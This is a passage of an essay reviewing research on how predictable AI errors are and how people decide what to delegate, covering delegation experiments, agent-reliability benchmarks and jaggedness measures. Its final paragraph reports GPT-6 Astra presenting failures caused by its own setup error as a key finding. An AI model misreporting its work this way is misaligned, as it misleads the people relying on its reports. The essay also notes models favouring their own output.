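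Longer experience doesn't necessarily correct this. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. Colours marked two sets of problems, one easy and one hard. People answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI got 66% of each set right, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, only 55% of participants chose that policy after the 60 decisions, and 34% gave every problem to the AI. Projection explains the error, because people who see the AI do better on hard problems assume that it must also do better on easy ones.

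People chose better when the researchers described the AI as a "black box" and removed its humanlike features. With this presentation, 73% chose the best policy and only 15% gave the AI everything. The change involved no instruction, unlike the prompting overview at Boston Consulting Group, which may have made consultants worse on the brand case. The change seems to have worked by making people less sure that they understood the AI. The experiment had only 117 participants, and giving the AI everything was only slightly worse than the best policy, since it would have got 66% right overall instead of 72%.

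General knowledge about AI looks less promising. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study who scored higher on AI literacy had more confidence in the AI before they had seen it do anything. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding which tasks to give to AI, cites findings by Fernandes and colleagues that people became worse at detecting AI errors as they relied on AI more, without becoming less confident, and that greater AI literacy did not solve the problem.

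What people hear about a model can also still affect their view of it after they have used it. In Morabito, McDonald and colleagues' *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), 162 people each used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. They first read a page that described either the model they were about to use or a stronger or weaker one from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have read that it was GPT-5. They then worked with the model to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

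The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no detectable effect on it. However, people who had read an inflated description began with a higher opinion of the model than those who had read a deflated one, and the gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close. Changes in opinion depended on whether the model had met expectations and on how confident people had become in working with it, and had no clear relation to the quality of their work. Frequent chatbot users were just as susceptible to the descriptions.

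Part of this result may be a measurement problem. The quality of a funny acronym is hard to judge, and the human graders agreed with one another only modestly, which would hide a weak link between quality and opinion. The study also lasted a single session and asked for general impressions rather than predictions of particular failures. Still, people often choose which tasks to give AI based on a colleague's recommendation, which may depend a good deal on the model's reputation.

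### Whether newer models are easier to predict

Zhou and colleagues found no clear improvement in difficulty concordance up to GPT-4, and the models that followed instructions best were less concordant than the raw models they came from. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed at easy questions or tried to answer ones far beyond their abilities. Because these examples were hand-picked, they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

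Models have improved a lot since then and are much more reliable on easy tasks, but GPT-6.2 Astra still missed a few of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

People can get better at predicting whether a model will be right simply because the model becomes more accurate. Someone who expects every answer to be right will be correct 80% of the time about a model with 80% accuracy and 98% of the time about one with 98% accuracy. That person has learned nothing about where the model fails and would still delegate every task it gets wrong. A fair test of whether newer models are more predictable would measure whether people give wrong answers a lower chance of being correct than right ones. Rarer errors could make wrong answers harder to predict, because users would see fewer examples to learn from.

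## Experiments that vary predictability and hold accuracy fixed

Newer AI models usually make fewer errors than older ones and also make different ones, so comparing real models can't show which change matters more to users. Researchers who simulate an AI can hold its accuracy fixed and vary only how predictable its errors are. To show that predictability matters more than the error rate, they also need a test in which accuracy improves while the errors become harder to predict.

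### Learning when Marvin is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran the first kind of test as a game. Workers paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk inspected objects, such as small red circles, on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to mark each object as defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Workers saw the result of each choice immediately.

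These are the payoffs of the earlier two-agent example with L = 4, so a worker should accept only if Marvin's chance of being right is above 80%. The researchers had defined a defect at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Most workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker who made several costly mistakes before learning a simple rule, that Marvin always failed on small circles. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue ones. About halfway through the 100 rounds, the worker realised that colour was irrelevant, and made the best choice from then on.

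The researchers then tested more complicated rules. Marvin failed on one kind of object for some workers, such as red squares, and on two kinds for others, such as red squares and small circles. Workers scored higher when it failed on only one kind. Scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. But scores rose when more features defined the exception, as when Marvin failed only on objects that were red, square and small. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Users may therefore cope better with an AI that fails on one narrow kind of case than with one that fails on several unrelated kinds.

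### What random errors do to the value of a rule

In the next comparison, Marvin broke its own rule some of the time. We can calculate from the payoffs how much this would cost a worker who knew the rule perfectly. For the table, we assume that Marvin is right 80% of the time overall in every version, so accepting everything earns nothing on average.

| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on all other objects | Best average earnings per object |
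|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.2 cents |
| 85% | 0% | 3.1 cents |
| 70% | 0% | 2.9 cents |
| 85% | 15% | 0.9 cents |

In the first three versions, Marvin is always right about objects that don't fit the rule, so the worker can safely accept all of those answers. The randomness only leads to some needless computing. In the last version, the worker can't safely accept Marvin's answer on any object, and most of the value disappears even though Marvin is as accurate as before.

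The workers' choices followed a similar pattern. In the first three versions, the share who chose correctly rose over time. In the last, it barely rose and stayed close to 50%, although someone who knew the rule would have chosen correctly about 85% of the time. Reasonable caution may explain part of that shortfall. Accepting an object outside the rule earned only 1 cent on average in this version, so a worker who kept pressing "compute" lost very little.

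Bansal and colleagues also report that when Marvin erred on 70% of the objects that fit the rule, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Unpredictability seems to have led people to refuse good work. But some of those rounds must have involved objects that fit the rule, and refusing was sensible there because Marvin was usually wrong about such objects.

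The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of errors affects how well people use an AI, separately from how many errors there are. The size of the effect is less certain because each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the quarter with the worst scores to remove people who weren't trying. That probably also removed workers who tried but never found the rule, which would make Marvin's errors look easier to learn than they were.

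### When a more accurate version does worse

The companion work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), examined the tradeoff between accuracy and predictability. Workers played 150 rounds with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of error. For others, the new version failed on objects that the old one had handled correctly.

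Compatible updates improved the combined performance of worker and AI. Incompatible ones made it worse, despite the gain in accuracy.

The Marvin payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose a worker has learned to accept exactly the 80 objects in every 100 that the old version gets right, which earns $3.20. A compatible update fixes five of the 20 errors, so the AI is right about 85 objects. The worker still earns $3.20 with the old habits, and $3.40 after learning to accept the five corrected answers. An incompatible update might fix 15 errors and introduce ten new ones. The AI is again right about 85 objects, but the same worker now accepts ten wrong answers and earns 70 × $0.04 − 10 × $0.16 = $1.20.

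This is the clearest experimental case in which predictability outweighed accuracy, but it is limited because the accuracy gain was only five percentage points and the harm came from a change in the pattern of errors. Performance stabilized once workers had adjusted to the new version, so the loss was partly due to relearning. A company that replaces its model every few months would face that loss repeatedly, and may not know when to expect it if the developer changes the model without announcing it.

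Developers can't assume that ordinary improvements will be compatible. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training a classifier on more data made it more accurate but could leave compatibility low. It proposes penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility.

### Steady automation and complacent operators

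Older research on cockpit automation seems to point the other way. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people noticed far fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account for the US Navy, describes the experiment in detail. In a simple flight simulator, 24 adults steered towards a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges. The system corrected most of the sixteen faults in each ten-minute block, and the operator had to catch the rest. Operators knew that the system was imperfect, but the researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel.

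In the constant-reliability group, half of the operators had a system that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%), and the other half had one that caught nine (56.25%). In the variable-reliability group, the system alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average system reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups.

The two groups performed similarly in the first block but differed significantly in every later one. Operators with the varying system soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant system kept missing many. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group improved but still did not catch up.

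Within the constant group, whether the system caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults had no significant effect on how closely people watched, although changing the steadiness of the error rate did. With so few operators in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the error rate.

The result is compatible with the Marvin experiments because only the system's failure rate was predictable here, not which fault it would miss next. Knowing the rate made people comfortable but didn't help them work out where to look.

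The constant group in effect delegated more, since it left more of the monitoring to the machine. This supports the idea that unsteady performance discourages delegation, though here that was useful. People became complacent only when they were busy. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when operators had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Someone who delegates work to an agent in order to do something else is more like the busy operators.

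Complacency can also drop quickly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave people an aid for identifying faults, and varied how long it took to fail and whether it had failed before. Failures changed both trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did, so a user's confidence may depend on how recently the AI made a visible mistake as well as on how often it makes one.

### Mistakes at easy tasks

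The kind of mistake an aid makes also matters. In two laboratory experiments, participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid sometimes missed easy targets that people could see for themselves trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall than those whose aid failed only on difficult trials. False alarms had much the same effect as misses.

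Participants took the aid's errors on easy targets as a sign that it was poor at everything, much like the people in the earlier experiments who judged ChatGPT by human standards. An aid that fails only on easy targets is in principle a convenient partner, because its errors follow a simple rule and the person can find the easy targets and leave the hard ones to the machine. But predictable errors help only if the user recognises the pattern and believes it will hold, so a jagged system could put people off even if its errors were perfectly regular.

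### Why people abandon a better forecaster

Experiments on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms them, offer a different explanation for refusing to delegate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants.

In the first experiment, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants practised on 15 students and saw how far off their own forecasts were. Others saw the model's errors, or both sets of errors, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

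The model was better than the human forecasters in all five experiments. But participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than participants who had not, even when they had watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Seeing that the model was imperfect changed participants' choice of forecaster. The model's accuracy was the same whether or not they had seen its errors, so the error rate alone can't explain the difference. The unpredictability of individual errors doesn't explain it well either, because participants had to use one forecaster for all ten students, and knowing which forecasts the model would get wrong would have helped little.

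People may be comparing the algorithm with a target instead of with the alternative. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti on this preference. It also describes an experiment in which participants learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal, then kept to human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This is close to the rival view that agents fail too often, except that it is unreasonable to reject an algorithm for missing a goal that the human misses more often.

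Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*, tested the explanation in nine studies with 4,820 participants and found that the first unit of error bothers people more than later ones. For example, suppose dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error. A forecaster who is always off by 4 causes a dissatisfaction of 2. A forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 8 the other half has the same average error, but causes an average dissatisfaction of about 1.4.

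Participants preferred the more variable forecaster when average performance was equal. They were also less likely to use even the best possible algorithm in domains where outcomes were hard to predict, because uncertainty lowers the algorithm's chance of a near-perfect answer. They turned instead to their own judgement, which was worse on average, because they thought it might get the answer exactly right. Their reluctance to use the algorithm therefore does not show that unpredictability itself deters delegation.

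The preference for variable performance is some of the best evidence against the claim that unpredictability keeps people from delegating. But the comparison involves modest forecasting errors. An agent's worst mistake might be to delete a customer's records, and people who would take a chance on a forecast may not accept that risk.

Algorithm aversion also depends on the situation. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The experiments measured how much weight people gave to the advice, so participants could accept part of it, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to hand over the decision completely.

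*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that the amount they could modify them hardly mattered. People who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the algorithm was superior. Being able to make changes did not make the algorithm's original errors rarer or easier to foresee. Some reluctance to delegate may therefore come from not wanting to give up control, and better information about errors would not remove it.

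### Warnings, confidence displays and language models

Displaying an AI's confidence had no significant benefit on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, although such displays are meant to warn users which answers to doubt.

Explanations don't seem to add much either. In experiments with 1,626 people, an AI helped participants judge whether book and beer reviews were positive and answer logic questions from the law-school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did not do significantly better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they can increase delegation without helping people decide what to delegate.

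In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to occasionally offer ungrammatical suggestions. Participants who read about how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who read about what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Like the prompting overview given to the Boston consultants, the explanation of how the assistant worked may have encouraged people to rely on it without showing them which suggestions to doubt. The sample is small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

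More specific information might work better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test an AI on different groups of cases and tell users how it performs on each. This would give Marvin's workers the rule at the start instead of leaving them to discover it through mistakes. The approach depends on the developer finding the important groups, and it can't help with errors that occur at random.

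Researchers have rarely compared error patterns directly, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes, even with newer systems. The strongest tests of predictability at equal accuracy still mainly use artificial classifiers and cockpit simulations.

### From coloured shapes to a day's work

Marvin's errors followed a rule based on features that workers could see, such as colour and size. An agent preparing a market report, by contrast, may fail because of a misleading file that the user has not opened. Adding visible features lowered scores in the game, and Gans's model likewise implies that learning slows sharply when tasks differ in many ways.

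The workers also got immediate and unambiguous feedback. A person who delegates one task each working day, with each task a day's work, would need nearly five months to get through 100 rounds, and the developer might replace the model before then. Some errors would stay hidden for longer, and many results would be only partly right, so the person would learn less from each round than the workers did. The laboratory estimates of how quickly people learn therefore look optimistic for long tasks.

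The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge. A worker who accepted a bad recommendation from Marvin lost 16 cents, whereas a firm could lose a client over a bad report. People might search harder for the pattern of errors when more depends on it, or stop delegating before they have seen enough failures to find it. The workers could also get a correct answer at once by pressing the compute button and giving up 4 cents, but someone who distrusts an agent's market report has to check it or write it again.

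## Benchmark evidence on how predictable AI agents are

Researchers wrote the rule that Marvin's errors followed, but real agents come without one. An ordinary benchmark does little to reveal any pattern in their errors, because its designers usually run each task once and report the share the agent got right. They can learn more by running the same task several times, rewording it, and asking the agent how confident it is in the result.

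Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did all of this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA, a general test for AI assistants, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

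The agents did every task five times with identical instructions. They also did each task with five rewordings of its instructions, with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, and with data in unfamiliar formats. After each task, the agents rated their confidence in their work.

### Succeeding at the same task twice

For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Its consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

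(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task in 80% of runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The score falls to 0.04 at a 60% success rate and to 0 at 50%. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because the user knows what to expect from either.

A standard benchmark would give the same score to the two office agents described at the start, because each is right 90% of the time. But the agent that fails only at reconciling invoices has a consistency of 1, while the one that occasionally fails at every kind of task has a consistency of 0.64.

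Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in all 15 models, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Inconsistency also creates a gap between how often an agent succeeds at least once in several tries and how often it succeeds every time. An agent with an 80% chance on every task will almost certainly solve a given task at least once in five tries, but it will solve it all five times only about a third of the time. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 80% on both measures. *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's summary of its results, reports a substantial gap between the two measures for every model.

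The true consistency is probably somewhat lower than the measured one. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will often get the same result at least four times by luck, so it would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each word, to zero wherever they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. People who use a higher temperature to get better answers may see more variation.

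Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its approach varies more. The agents also tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. That may not matter to someone who wants only the result, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Costs also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA, so a user could be unsure of the bill even when the answer was reliable.

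Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but they differed much more in how they handled rewording. An AI travel agent that books the right flight for someone who asks to leave on "Friday morning" should do the same for someone who writes "Friday AM", but many models lost accuracy after this kind of rewording. The newest models generally did a little better.

The score for rewording may make agents look more predictable than they are. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that got 60 of 100 tasks right, and then a different set of 60 right after rewording, would get a perfect score.

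### Confidence that cannot single out a failure

An inconsistent agent would still be easy to delegate to if it reliably warned users when it was likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested two properties such a warning needs.

The calibration measure groups tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of tasks the agent got right. The discrimination measure is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. An agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5 on discrimination, if ties count as half.

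An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its success rate, but its reports don't help the user identify which tasks failed. Suppose another agent reports 60% after every success and 40% after every failure. It is badly calibrated, but a user who accepts only results above 50% will accept every success and no failures.

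| | Always says 80% | Says 60% on successes, 40% on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier-based score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Value per task to the user | 0.8 − 0.2L | 0.8 |

The bottom row uses the payoffs from the economic models, where a right answer is worth 1 and an uncaught error subtracts L. If L is 2, the agent that always reports 80% is worth half as much as the other. If L is above 4, its user should not delegate to it.

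The Brier score is the average, over all tasks, of the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It reflects both calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that higher is better, and use the result as their only measure of predictability in the overall reliability score. Both agents in the table score 0.84 on this measure. The separate discrimination figure is much more useful for deciding which outputs to trust.

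Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no noticeable improvement and got worse in some of the newest models. Agents' stated confidence is therefore closer to their overall success rate than before, but it is not clearly a better guide to which of their answers are wrong.

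Some of this may be measurement error. An agent that solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key will look overconfident, and predictability improved for almost every agent when the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. Any wrong answer keys in GAIA would also make agents look overconfident. In addition, an agent that gets about 80% of the 26 airline tasks right fails only about five, which is little evidence for judging its warnings.

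Rabanser and colleagues think developers have probably trained for calibration deliberately, which would explain why it improved. If so, discrimination might also improve with deliberate training, and the lack of progress so far would be weak evidence that it can't.

After the agent had finished, the researchers asked how confident it was. A warning at that point can help a user decide which reports to check, but it comes too late to stop a refund that the agent has already issued. It also doesn't show whether the user could have foreseen the failure before handing over the task. The earlier experiments tested people's predictions, but mostly on simple questions rather than the longer work in this benchmark. Neither the experiments nor the benchmark shows how well an experienced user can predict which future tasks an agent will get wrong.

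Agents may also be worse at judging open-ended work, which has no answer key. Hong reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday tasks, they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias would express high confidence in the mediocre reports that a user most needs to catch.

### How far higher accuracy solves the problem

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim to be certain every time. But they call the argument "practically vacuous" because current agents are far from perfect on realistic work and benchmark designers keep finding harder tasks. They add that two equally accurate agents can still differ in whether each keeps failing on the same tasks.

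Their reply is right about agents with middling accuracy, but higher accuracy helps well before it reaches 100%. Consistency is lowest when an agent has the same chance of success on every task, so with an average accuracy of a it can't fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.92 at 98%. With the payoffs above, a user should delegate everything to an agent with 98% accuracy, even if they can't foresee any of its errors, unless an error does more than 49 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Some work carries such stakes, but most emails and spreadsheets don't.

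The same point applies to the study's main finding, that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Overall reliability, the average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Whether the agent gets the same result each time makes up a third of the consistency score and so a ninth of the total, while variation in its steps and costs makes up two ninths. Robustness to failing tools and changed formats was already near its maximum for most models, so it had little room to rise. The nearly flat trend is consistent with users being no better able to predict failures, but doesn't measure this directly.

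Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of errors out of this average so that many good results cannot hide a rare disaster. They multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, by the seriousness of the breach. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and few of the breaches were severe. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. In the economic models, fewer severe errors mean a smaller L, which makes delegating to an agent more worthwhile even if its mistakes are no easier to predict.

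Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated conditions of use and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence is no longer valid once the model, its instructions or its tools change. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so a firm that has moved to a newer agent cannot assume that these results apply to it.

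Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the matter to a person. GAIA would normally count an unanswered task as a failure. Benchmarks that score only finished tasks therefore give no credit for behaviour that would make delegation safer, and developers who train models to do well on them have an incentive to remove that behaviour.

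### Sixteen answers to easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests newer models, though on single questions instead of tasks that need tools. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four similar ones, and each model answered every question four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of families, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

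Kelly and colleagues argue that this kind of inconsistency leaves people confused about where models are worth using. More encouragingly, Astra's errors in their data were concentrated in a few families. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8%, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It actually did so in 92.4%. All its errors were therefore in the remaining 7.6%, where it got about 29% of the answers wrong.

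Astra's failures on easy questions thus fell mostly in the same families of questions, although the outcome of any single try could vary. Someone with the full results could avoid nearly all of these failures by doing a small share of the work themselves. An ordinary user would find it harder to identify the bad families. If the errors were spread evenly across those families, a user who tested Astra on a question from one of them would see a right answer 71% of the time, and four right answers in a row about a quarter of the time. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that a kind of task is safe to delegate.

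Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with picture questions than with text. Users could therefore start by checking any answer that depends on looking closely at a picture. They would also end up checking many correct answers, and they would miss about a quarter of the errors.

The questions are deliberately unrepresentative of everyday work. Kelly and colleagues collected failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions in the same spirit. The first question of each family had to be one that at least one of five models, including the small and cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could relate to it, and that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model.

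### Measuring the shape of the frontier

If failures cluster in a few areas, developers may be able to fix those areas and make the frontier smoother. In Gans's model, extra capability shrinks all the gaps in proportion, which implies that extra capability alone won't smooth the frontier. Morris and colleagues proposed a jaggedness index in January 2026 that could be used to check whether successive versions of an AI model are becoming less jagged.

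In the worked example, the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 between two versions of Gemini came mostly from improvement where the model was weak. Its score on visual puzzles rose by about 1.5 human standard deviations, while its score in competition mathematics rose by 0.3.

But the mathematics score had little room to rise, because the newer model averaged 14.25 out of 15 on the competition, AIME. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, regardless of its weaknesses elsewhere. When a model's strong subjects reach the maximum score and its weak ones keep improving, the index will fall even if the real gap between them stays the same or grows. A fair test of smoothing needs benchmarks on which the best models can still improve.

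The result also depends on how the tester divides up the work. Morris and colleagues describe profiles based on about ten to twenty mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, on practical skills, or on how people actually use a model. A short list is easy to read but can hide a serious weakness within a broad category. The practical lists are much longer. An American government classification has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A long list is more useful for deciding what to delegate, because a manager wants to know how well a model reconciles invoices, not how well it reasons in general. But it would take far more work to fill in for every new model.

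Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the profile users perceive. A large mismatch could mean that users don't know the model well or that the benchmarks don't represent users' work. This comparison would come close to measuring unpredictability, because it covers users' beliefs as well as the model's abilities. Morris and colleagues leave the measurements for later research.

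### Evidence for a general ability

Although AI capability is jagged, a model's results on different tasks are closely related. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, meaning that models which did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on the same regularity to combine many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The index also allows a rough comparison between subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If the scales are comparable, the gap between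 its best and worst subjects is modest, equal to about five months of progress at the frontier. A model released half a year later might be as good at software engineering as Astra is at mathematics.

This evidence is useful for choosing a model but much less useful for choosing tasks, because a general factor describes differences between models, while a user needs to know how one model's performance differs between tasks. If every model scored 30 points lower at reading pictures than at reading text, the two scores would be perfectly correlated across models, but each model would still have the same large gap. Similarly, an average over many software benchmarks can look smooth while the model fails on particular kinds of bug.

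Research that predicts success on individual tasks more directly challenges the idea that AI failures are unpredictable. Morris and colleagues point to *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), which proposes rating tasks by their cognitive demands. Its lead author, Lexin Zhou, also led the earlier study of whether any easy tasks are safe. Zhou and colleagues rated tasks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge they need, and compared these demands with the abilities of 15 models. The ratings were better than the alternative methods they tried at predicting which questions a model would answer correctly, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

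The prediction uses only the task and the model's record, so it could in principle be made before anyone delegates the task. Gans's blind user lacks this foresight. A company could build the prediction into a tool that recommends which tasks to delegate, as Alibaba sorted its customers' chats. Prediction may be harder for an agent's day-long task than for a benchmark question, because some of the demands become clear only during the work. Inconsistent failures would also limit it. If an agent succeeds at a task in 80% of runs, even a perfect forecast can only give each run an 80% chance of success.

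### Rising tides and crashing waves

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study by MIT researchers, found that AI has mostly improved gradually across a broad range of job tasks (a "rising tide"), rather than going quickly from failing to succeeding at one narrow set of tasks after another (a "crashing wave"). The study used more than 3,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's classification of occupations, and workers from the relevant jobs judged the results. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the share that AI completed acceptably rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

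A tide of broad, gradual progress gives users time to adjust, but it can also make it harder to choose which tasks to delegate. For example, two agents might each get 65% of their tasks right. The first almost always succeeds on the shortest 65% and almost always fails on the rest, so its user can delegate by length alone. The second succeeds about 65% of the time on short and long tasks alike, so its user can't choose tasks by length. The second agent has the smoother frontier but is less predictable, unless the user can find some other feature that separates its successes from its failures.

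A 65% success rate also doesn't show whether the AI completes the same 65% of tasks every time or has a 65% chance of completing each one. Distinguishing the two requires repeated runs.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI's tests of everyday work show that a general score may be a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index in November 2026. But when Epoch's staff graded the models by hand on the group's own tasks, Hong reports, Astra met 65% of the standard for an employee and Fable met 82%.

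The comparison covers one small organisation's work, and a different employer might find the opposite. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The benchmark averages fewer than 20 tasks per field, so the results for any single field are uncertain. Still, the results are consistent with Gans's argument that a tool's value depends on the user's mix of tasks.

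Some of the difference may come from how much the agent has to work out for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to grasp what the user wants. He finds it highly useful when the set-up removes the need for that judgement. This is one commentator's view, based partly on other users' reactions. If it is right, an agent could solve a problem when the user specifies it fully but fail at the same problem when the user leaves something unsaid. A benchmark with precise instructions would not test for that failure.

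Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in October, when models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow. A pattern this simple gives users some idea of where models will fail, so they can keep the work that needs taste or judgement and delegate the rest.

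When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Setting such a limit is a routine technical step that a user might expect an excellent programmer to get right. Someone who read only the conclusion would have found a plausible result and no sign of a mistake.

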